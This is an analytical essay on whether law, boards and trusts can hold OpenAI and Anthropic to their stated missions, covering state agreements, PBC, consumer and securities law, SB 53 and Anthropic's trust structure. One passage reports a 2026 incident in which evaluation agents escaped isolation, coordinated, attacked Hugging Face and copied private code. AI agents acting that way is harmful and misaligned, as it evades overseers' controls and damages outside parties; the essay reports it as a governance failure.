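This agreement is much harder for OpenAI to get out of than a commitment on its website. OpenAI and California can end it only if both agree in writing, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. An attorney general has less reason than OpenAI's own board to release the company from it. The memorandum also records that California is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told it, whereas the researcher who joined OpenAI because of its Charter would have struggled to prove that they had relied on it.

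But only California can enforce the memorandum. It sets no fine for a breach, so a judge would have to decide how OpenAI should remedy one. If the attorney general objected to a change after receiving notice of it, he would presumably have to ask a court to stop it, with three weeks to prepare.

The rule about safety decisions is the most important and the hardest to apply. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee thinks a new model needs two more months of work on its defences against misuse, and the delay would cost the company $2 billion. The committee can order the delay. If the PBC's directors treat the problem as a safety issue, they must not consider the $2 billion. But if they decide that the remaining faults only make the product less reliable, they can weigh the money as usual. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how it decides which problems are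 safety issues.

The agreements also change the standing of the Charter. California requires the PBC to publish it and says it sets out the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice also says the PBC will use those principles. The clause about assisting a safer rival is one of them, so if OpenAI dropped or ignored it, a state official would have grounds to ask why, which is more than the researcher could do by herself. But it isn't clear whether the agreements apply to the Charter as it stood in 2025 or to whatever version OpenAI later publishes.

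An attorney general may also have reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. Six of the memorandum's nine opening statements of background concern OpenAI's ties to California and what it brings the state, such as jobs, tax revenue and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. The first undertaking listed is to keep both headquarters in the state. A state that wants a company to stay may hesitate to sue it, though Bonta and Jennings had both been willing to delay OpenAI's plans.

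Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final restructuring "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. That seems fair on the question of control, because the nonprofit now has the power, on paper, to stop a dangerous release, which it would not have had under the first plan.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the undertakings in early September 2026. Of 20 items, it rated OpenAI compliant on five, "presumed" compliant on eight and potentially in breach of three. It found no definite breaches. The eight presumptions mean only that outsiders had seen no sign of a breach. Nobody outside OpenAI and the two attorneys general's offices can check, for example, whether the meetings took place or what the committee's contract says.

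OpenAI settled one of the open items on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board too. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

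When the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval, nine people who have considered shareholders' interests as PBC directors must set those interests aside and decide again for the nonprofit. Sitting on both boards helps them know what the company is doing, but it also means they are checking their own decisions. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, a modest safeguard when billions of dollars are at stake. The PBC's own compliance chief helps provide the training.

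There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. At Musk's trial, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

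The committee's members are part-time directors, and by September there was no public sign that they had staff to help them. The memorandum requires the PBC to give the nonprofit what it reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the Foundation never asks for investigators to support the committee, the PBC hasn't broken this term. *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' review of the deal's first year, wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The critics' worry about staffing is reasonable, but the people to question are the Foundation's directors, who can demand help.

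*OpenAI Report Card* also overstates the agreement by implying that OpenAI must always put its mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit's directors must serve the mission in everything they do, but the PBC's directors have to set aside shareholders' interests only on safety and security. The report also repeats the claim that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission, which the company's tax returns only partly support. It accuses OpenAI of "self-dealing" through contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes. One is a $20 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. These are serious conflicts of interest. They would amount to self-dealing if one of the three had used his position at OpenAI to favour Cerebras, but owning the shares doesn't prove that. OpenAI agreed to have conflict-of-interest policies,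 but not to avoid such deals.

The Foundation's charitable spending has also started slowly. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and said that month that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half of one per cent of what its shares are now worth. Private foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent a year, which would be about $10 billion. But the Foundation can't easily raise that much, because its wealth is in shares of a company that hasn't yet sold stock to the public, and a new organisation that gave away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. Critics have a better reason to worry about what Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at Musk's trial. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the agreements give the nonprofit the final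 say on safety.

OpenAI faced a much harder test in July 2026. It had been evaluating how well its AI agents could hack, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied some of its private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluations on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

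OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" and said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. In August it promised new safeguards and an update to its safety framework, and slowed model training in the meantime. It has also urged California to require shutdown controls and independent audits by law. These steps are sensible, but they don't show what the committee knew before the attack.

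The attack by itself also doesn't show that OpenAI broke its agreement with California. The rule about safety decisions covers what the PBC's directors may consider. If engineers misjudged a danger and the directors never heard of it, OpenAI may have been careless without any director having put money first. The directors would have broken the rule if they had known about the escaped agents in June and let the tests continue to keep a product launch on schedule.

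The California attorney general's office has announced an investigation of the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. There is also a separate federal consumer-protection inquiry. The memorandum should help the California office whatever law it relies on. It requires OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations, and California agreed not to object to the restructuring only on condition that OpenAI hadn't left out any important facts. Investigators could ask when Kolter's committee first heard about the agents' message board, which OpenAI staff had noticed in May, and whether anyone on the committee had asked to stop the tests.

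## Whether corporate, consumer and securities law can enforce a stated mission

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general guards its assets for the public, as California's does for OpenAI. Other laws may still hold Anthropic to what it has said. Delaware law sets out what the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh, consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. California now also requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each law protects a different group, and people outside that group usually can't invoke it.

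### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. If Anthropic built a model that could help someone start an epidemic, its directors would have to consider the people the epidemic could harm, such as a farmer in Kenya who owns no shares.

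But she couldn't sue them for ignoring her, because under the same law directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company affects her or she would gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

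Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made it much easier to sue. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for trading from 19 November 2026, and at that price about 24,100 shares are enough to sue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so without the lower threshold for listed companies a plaintiff would have needed $30 billion in shares. OpenAI isn't listed yet. If its Foundation's 26 per cent is worth close to $200 billion, 2 per cent is worth about $15 billion, and few holders apart from the Foundation and Microsoft could reach that without combining their holdings.

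Someone who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the events they complain of took place. A critic therefore usually can't wait for a bad decision and then buy $2 million of shares in order to sue over it.

The plaintiff would then have to overcome the protection the law gives directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Suppose a board hears about the weapons flaw in the earlier example, debates it for a day, and releases the model rather than lose $1 billion. Many people would call that reckless, but the plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the board. If the board had taken expert advice, it could probably name several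 experts who agreed.

Damages are unlikely too. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest doesn't breach the duty of loyalty by balancing competing interests badly, and Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from damages for lesser failures. A successful plaintiff could usually get, at most, an order stopping the decision or sending it back to the board.

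A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about whether it met them. But the board chooses the standards, and the law doesn't require an independent check or publication of the report. A PBC's certificate or bylaws may add requirements, such as public reports or outside certification. A PBC may even make a failure to balance competing interests a breach of loyalty. Anyone judging how serious a PBC is about its mission could start by checking which of these options it has adopted.

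The law does more to allow directors to serve a mission than to make them do so. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own it, but he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have turned him down. Nobody knows how this will work at a company as large as Anthropic, since the listed PBCs so far, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller.

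### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. In 1983 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said it would treat a company's statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material.

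The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money. A company can therefore deceive its customers under Section 5 by failing to do what it sincerely promised, a difficulty that Friedman's rule against fraud leaves open. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of using Gmail users' information to launch a social network after telling them it would use the information only to provide email. The charge didn't depend on whether Google had meant to keep that promise when it made it.

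The FTC has also objected to companies changing their promises retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, had told customers that it wouldn't rent out their personal details, but later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to details it already held. In 2004 the FTC treated this as an unfair practice. An AI company that gives notice and changes its policy for future customers therefore faces much less legal risk than one that changes what existing customers have already paid for.

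Section 5 gives the FTC weak powers to punish deception. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Google's 2011 settlement imposed no fine but required outside privacy audits for 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* recounts that a year later the FTC accused Google of breaking that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million, a record at the time. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money.

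The larger obstacle to enforcing a mission is that it has to matter to customers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with spreadsheets probably wouldn't cancel because OpenAI had changed its mind about assisting a rival, and a researcher who joined OpenAI because of its Charter wasn't a customer. A hospital choosing between two models might care a great deal about how each company had tested them, but it couldn't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, because only the FTC can.

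On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed an FTC inquiry into AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, covering unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed both companies, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath.

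The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but as of 1 October it hadn't said whether anyone had broken the law (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its subpoenas show that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, and it can demand internal records that no journalist or watchdog could get.

Several states have gone further under their own consumer laws, which commonly allow fines for a first offence. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in a state court, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. Arizona's complaint also accuses OpenAI of moving away from its public-interest mission, according to Mint's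 *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Texas has sued both OpenAI and Altman, and its suit similarly contrasts the company's founding principles with its commercial expansion, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

OpenAI says it has worked with experts to add safeguards, and the states have yet to prove their claims. The mission seems to play a supporting part in these complaints. It helps explain why OpenAI might have cut corners, but the alleged deception concerns a product that people used. A mission statement probably can't play a larger part in a consumer case.

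### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must also show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. A company selling new shares is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, even if nobody meant to mislead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can also bring cases and seek fines.

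Mission statements usually fail securities law's test of materiality. Courts call a statement puffery if it is so vague or so plainly promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had told investors that it had established policies for complying with the law, and executives had affirmed the importance of integrity in its code of ethics. Regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business and barred it from enrolling new customers in some plans. The share price fell, and investors sued. A federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case, calling the statements in the code "a textbook example" of puffery. Companies often say that they take compliance seriously, and the court didn't think investors had treated this as a guarantee.

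The Supreme Court considered similar language in *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients an investment without telling them that another client had helped choose its contents and was betting against it. Goldman's shares fell, and shareholders argued that the bank's statements had kept the price too high until then.

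The Court held that before judges let such shareholders sue as a group, they must consider how generic a statement is, because a generic statement is less likely to affect a share price. It didn't rule that vague statements can never mislead. But in 2023 an appeals court applied the decision and broke up the group, which effectively ended the case, since few shareholders lose enough money to make suing alone worthwhile.

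Context can make vague words more definite. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors that it put safety first, and published accident rates to support this. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. A federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors, partly because Massey had used these statements to reassure them after an earlier fatal accident, and the company later settled for $265 million. An AI company that answers a scandal with detailed claims about its safety record may also find it hard to argue that those claims are puffery.

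Anthropic was cautious in its prospectus. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation and explains the duty to balance. According to the Los Angeles Times, the capitalised term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in 318 pages. But the newspaper also quotes warnings that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" and that the company's efforts to reduce catastrophic risks may fail.

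This isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since securities law encourages companies to admit what they can't guarantee. But it means that an investor who sued because AI had turned out badly for the world would almost certainly lose. She would have a better case over a false statement of fact. If Anthropic told buyers that it had tested a model when it hadn't, a warning about the future would be no defence. A company also risks liability if it describes a problem as something that might happen when it already has. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over risk disclosures that left out a privacy flaw the company had discovered.

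Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he's right, the filing weakens Anthropic's defence against investors who lose money because of its mission. They would have little ground for complaint if the company had told them plainly that this might happen, but they have more if it made the cost sound small.

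Even a perfect securities case protects only people who trade shares. If a company skips a safety test, beats its rival to market and doubles in value, its shareholders haven't lost anything, and the people it endangered have no claim under securities law.

### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with public safety directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes the law as requiring these large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and makes sure staff follow the rules.

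According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, catastrophic risk covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

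The most important clause for public commitments deals with breaches. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework" faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The penalty applies even if nobody bought anything, relied on the framework or lost money. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

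SB 53 also has its own rule against deception. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they have followed their framework. A narrower version applies to smaller frontier developers. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who passed on a test result that later proved mistaken would probably be safe. One who announced that all the tests were complete without asking anybody might not be, because a statement can be made in good faith and still be unreasonable.

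The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to another California Legislature analysis, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies send their assessments of internally used models to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals had also required outside audits.

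New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit duty that California dropped. That duty could matter more than larger fines, because an attorney general can't penalise a company for skipping a test without finding out that it did.

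SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, but only for a narrow set of disasters. It does not enforce a mission as such. A company could concentrate power in a few hands, keep all the benefits of AI for its shareholders and race every rival without breaking it.

### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer, a listed public benefit corporation (PBC), publishes a framework in January. The company pledges to spend 60 days before each release testing whether the new model could help with biological weapons. In June a rival is about to launch, so the chief executive releases a new model without the test. The company leaves the pledge on its website and does not disclose that it skipped the test.

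| Law | Who could act | Main difficulty | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's PBC law | Shareholders with $2 million in shares who already held some in June | The lenient standard for directors' decisions | Probably an order to reconsider or to run the test |
| Section 5 | The FTC | Showing that the pledge mattered to customers | An order, with fines if the company breaks it |
| Securities law | The SEC, and investors who bought at an inflated price | The pledge may have been sincere in January | Fines, and compensation for investors' losses |
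| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Finding out | Up to $1 million for each violation |

The company's silence is the main difficulty in the securities case. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence supports a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. If the framework reads "we test every model for 60 days", that sentence became false in June, and investors who bought later could rely on it. If it reads "we will test every model", the company can argue that it honestly stated its plans in January. Courts disagree about when a company must correct a statement that has gone out of date.

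The FTC has less to prove, because it can act on a misleading omission and needn't show intent. It would want evidence that customers cared, such as a hospital's purchasing form that asked how the company tested its models, or an advertisement that mentioned the pledge.

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. A company that skipped the test would therefore have to admit it, leave out information the law requires, or lie. Admitting it would give the attorney general grounds for a case, and omitting the information or lying would add a second violation.

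A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with what a large developer might gain by breaking a pledge. In the earlier invented example of a 60-day pledge, the penalty would raise the expected cost of breaking it only from $125 million to $125.5 million, while the gain would be $100 million. If a rival's launch raised the gain to $1 billion, the penalty would make no practical difference.

SB 53 could have a larger effect through corporate law. Delaware gives directors wide freedom to make bad decisions, but doesn't let them knowingly break the law for profit. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, Leo Strine, then a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that the state's law "does not charter law breakers". Under SB 53, a board that approved the release without the test would be breaking a statute as well as its own policy. Shareholders could then accuse the directors of acting in bad faith,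 and a company can't exempt its directors from paying damages for that. Because this claim isn't about how directors balance competing interests, shareholders don't need to own $2 million in shares to bring it.

The case would still be hard to win. The shareholders would need proof that the directors knew about the skipped test, and they would have to persuade a court that the board couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue. Any damages would go to the company, not to the public. But directors may read a framework more carefully if they might have to pay damages themselves than if their company risks a $1 million fine.

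The chief executive could have avoided most of this by changing the company's framework first. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish it and the reasons for it. The company could cut the test from 60 days to five, release the model within a week and explain the change three weeks later, although its report at launch would have to describe the testing it had done. The law makes it risky to break a pledge in secret, but a company may still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

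### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

If companies can be punished for breaking public commitments, they have a reason to make fewer of them. The company in the example would have been safer if it had pledged only "appropriate" testing, and safer still if it had pledged nothing. If its lawyers respond by removing every number and date from its policies, staff and critics will have nothing specific to cite.

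The objection is strong against consumer and securities law, because both punish false statements but neither requires a company to make a pledge. It is weaker against SB 53, because a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing no framework. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company needn't fear punishment for an honest error in describing its work.

Little would be lost if liability discouraged pledges that a company would abandon at the first threat of a lawsuit, because such pledges give readers false confidence. Readers might be better off with a shorter list that the company expects to keep. But liability would do harm if it also discouraged ambitious goals that a company sincerely means to pursue but may not reach. Anthropic's roadmap, which sets public targets, is one attempt to keep such goals separate from commitments. Courts and regulators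 could encourage that distinction by treating a missed target leniently when the company had labelled it honestly, and by being much stricter about claims that it had already done something.

Legislators can also decide what every developer must promise. SB 53 specifies only the subjects a framework must cover. A company must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release, but it may set the danger threshold wherever it likes and choose a test that its models will easily pass.

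## Whether boards, trusts and employees can hold leaders to a mission

The law leaves most of these decisions to the company, so holding it to its mission depends largely on the people inside it. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who abandons the mission, and employees can refuse to work for one. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

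### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in 2023, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four voted Altman out. They clearly had the legal power to do it. The board belonged to the nonprofit, which controlled the business, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote.

The directors said Altman hadn't been consistently candid with them, but they gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and every director who had removed him except Adam D'Angelo left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

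A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. The episode therefore shows what happened when directors removed a popular leader without persuading others that he deserved it, but it doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous product.

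In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the matter disappear. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. His account makes the directors look less arbitrary than they did in 2023, but badly prepared.

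The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement or make Microsoft be patient. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That argument has some basis, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to keep a business alive. But a collapse probably wouldn't have stopped the work, because the staff could have continued it at Microsoft with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have lost their influence over the work, perhaps with little other effect.

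They might have done better with a successor the staff would accept, a written explanation ready on the first day, and an assurance that employees could still sell their shares, none of which is a legal power.

Zico Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that nobody had resisted his safety committee's requests to delay models. A delay does the staff little harm and leaves their leader in place, while the chief executive's dismissal threatened everyone's job and shares at once. A board may therefore find it much easier to delay a model than to dismiss a chief executive, though dismissal is the greater power.

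### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later set up a more complicated division of power at their own company. In the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, Anthropic says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that the company responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The trustees are supposed to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

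The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust agreement may contain further rules, which Anthropic hadn't published by early October. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

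Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Its recent recruits include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, who was appointed in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). Both are distinguished, but neither made his name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first five trustees, but he has left and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter if trustees had to judge a technical argument that a model was safe.

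The trustees and founders exercise their power through special shares, which pay their holders nothing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Ordinary matters, one vote per share; 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
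| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Press reports differ on how many of the seven directors the trust elects. Stokel-Walker and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) say four, while Boston 25 News says three. Anthropic writes on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who form a majority of the board. That majority must be at least four, but "generally" leaves room for an exception. Boston 25 News reads the filing to mean that the trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but can't appoint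 or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

The founders' influence over that committee depends on an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a founder help decide who takes the seat that would give the trust's candidates a majority.

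The trust hasn't always used its power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that when Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect only a few directors, and that the number would gradually rise. By 2026 they could elect four, a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and according to loops the seat was still empty about five months later, on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the rules then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

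Others can also override the trust. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust experimental and said a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees side with them. The number of Class E votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

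Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *7 people will control voting power*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the arrangement begins to end, and after another 450 days Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The employees' Class E shares expire with it, but the trust can keep its seats.

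### A release that the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $10 billion over six months. Outside testers report that a skilled user could get it to help with a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and most of the other founders think the safeguards are good enough. All five trustees want to hold the model back until the testers are satisfied.

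The trustees can't order a delay, because they advise the company's leaders and choose directors but don't manage the business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also can't directly dismiss Amodei. The board might not make the decision either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to leave such a release to the board.

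Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees one veto, over risk reports that rely on how dangerous rivals' models are. But the executives could avoid that veto by arguing that Anthropic's model is safe enough whatever rivals do.

So the trustees take their case to the directors. The three elected by the trust alone agree to a delay, but the three elected by the founders' votes don't. If the seventh director favours the release, the model goes on sale by four votes to three. The trustees could replace any of their own three directors, but that wouldn't give them a fourth vote, and they can't replace the seventh unless the nominating committee agrees.

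The trustees couldn't count on the support of all three directors they elected either. A director has to use his own judgement, and he may think the trustees are wrong. They could replace him, but that could take weeks, and Anthropic could release the model in a day.

If the seventh director sides with the trustees, the board can hold the model back and dismiss Amodei if he defies it. The founders can't use their 50.1 per cent to remove the trust's directors. They would have to overrule the trust itself, which on Mowshowitz's reading requires the employees' support.

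This gives some employees a role that OpenAI's staff had to take for themselves. Those who have pledged the most shares to charity have the most votes, and they lose less from a lower share price because they would have given much of the money away. They still have a reason to want a higher price, since it means more money for the causes they chose. They also work for the founders and probably admire them. OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

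The founders could threaten to leave as well, and many of the staff might follow. Anthropic's trustees would then be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were, because they could show everyone the testers' report. The founders might also disagree among themselves, and if four of the seven thought the testers were right, they could use the Class F share against Amodei.

OpenAI's safety committee could stop the same release directly, although most of the nonprofit's directors also help run the company that would lose the money. Anthropic's trustees are less involved in the business but don't have that power. Anthropic could give it to them without giving them control of the company, for instance by letting any four trustees delay a release for 60 days while the board considered it.

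### Whether founder control protects the mission

Anthropic argues that its founders should keep control because they understand the mission best. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, it called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests.

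Founder control does address one of the dangers Hart and Zingales described, in which a bidder buys a scrupulous company from its small shareholders and runs it only for money. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9 per cent of the ordinary votes. The prospectus warns that the structure may make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC.

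The founders have more at stake than the trustees do. According to Financial Express' *Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*, each founder had around 243 million Class A shares at the end of September, counting certain stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth, each would lose $2 billion on paper. They have all promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so each would lose about $400 million of the money they mean to keep. That is still a lot of money, but people whose main goal was to be rich wouldn't have made the pledge.

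Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." This statement goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic commits to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so Amodei won't be able to say later that shareholders made him break his word.

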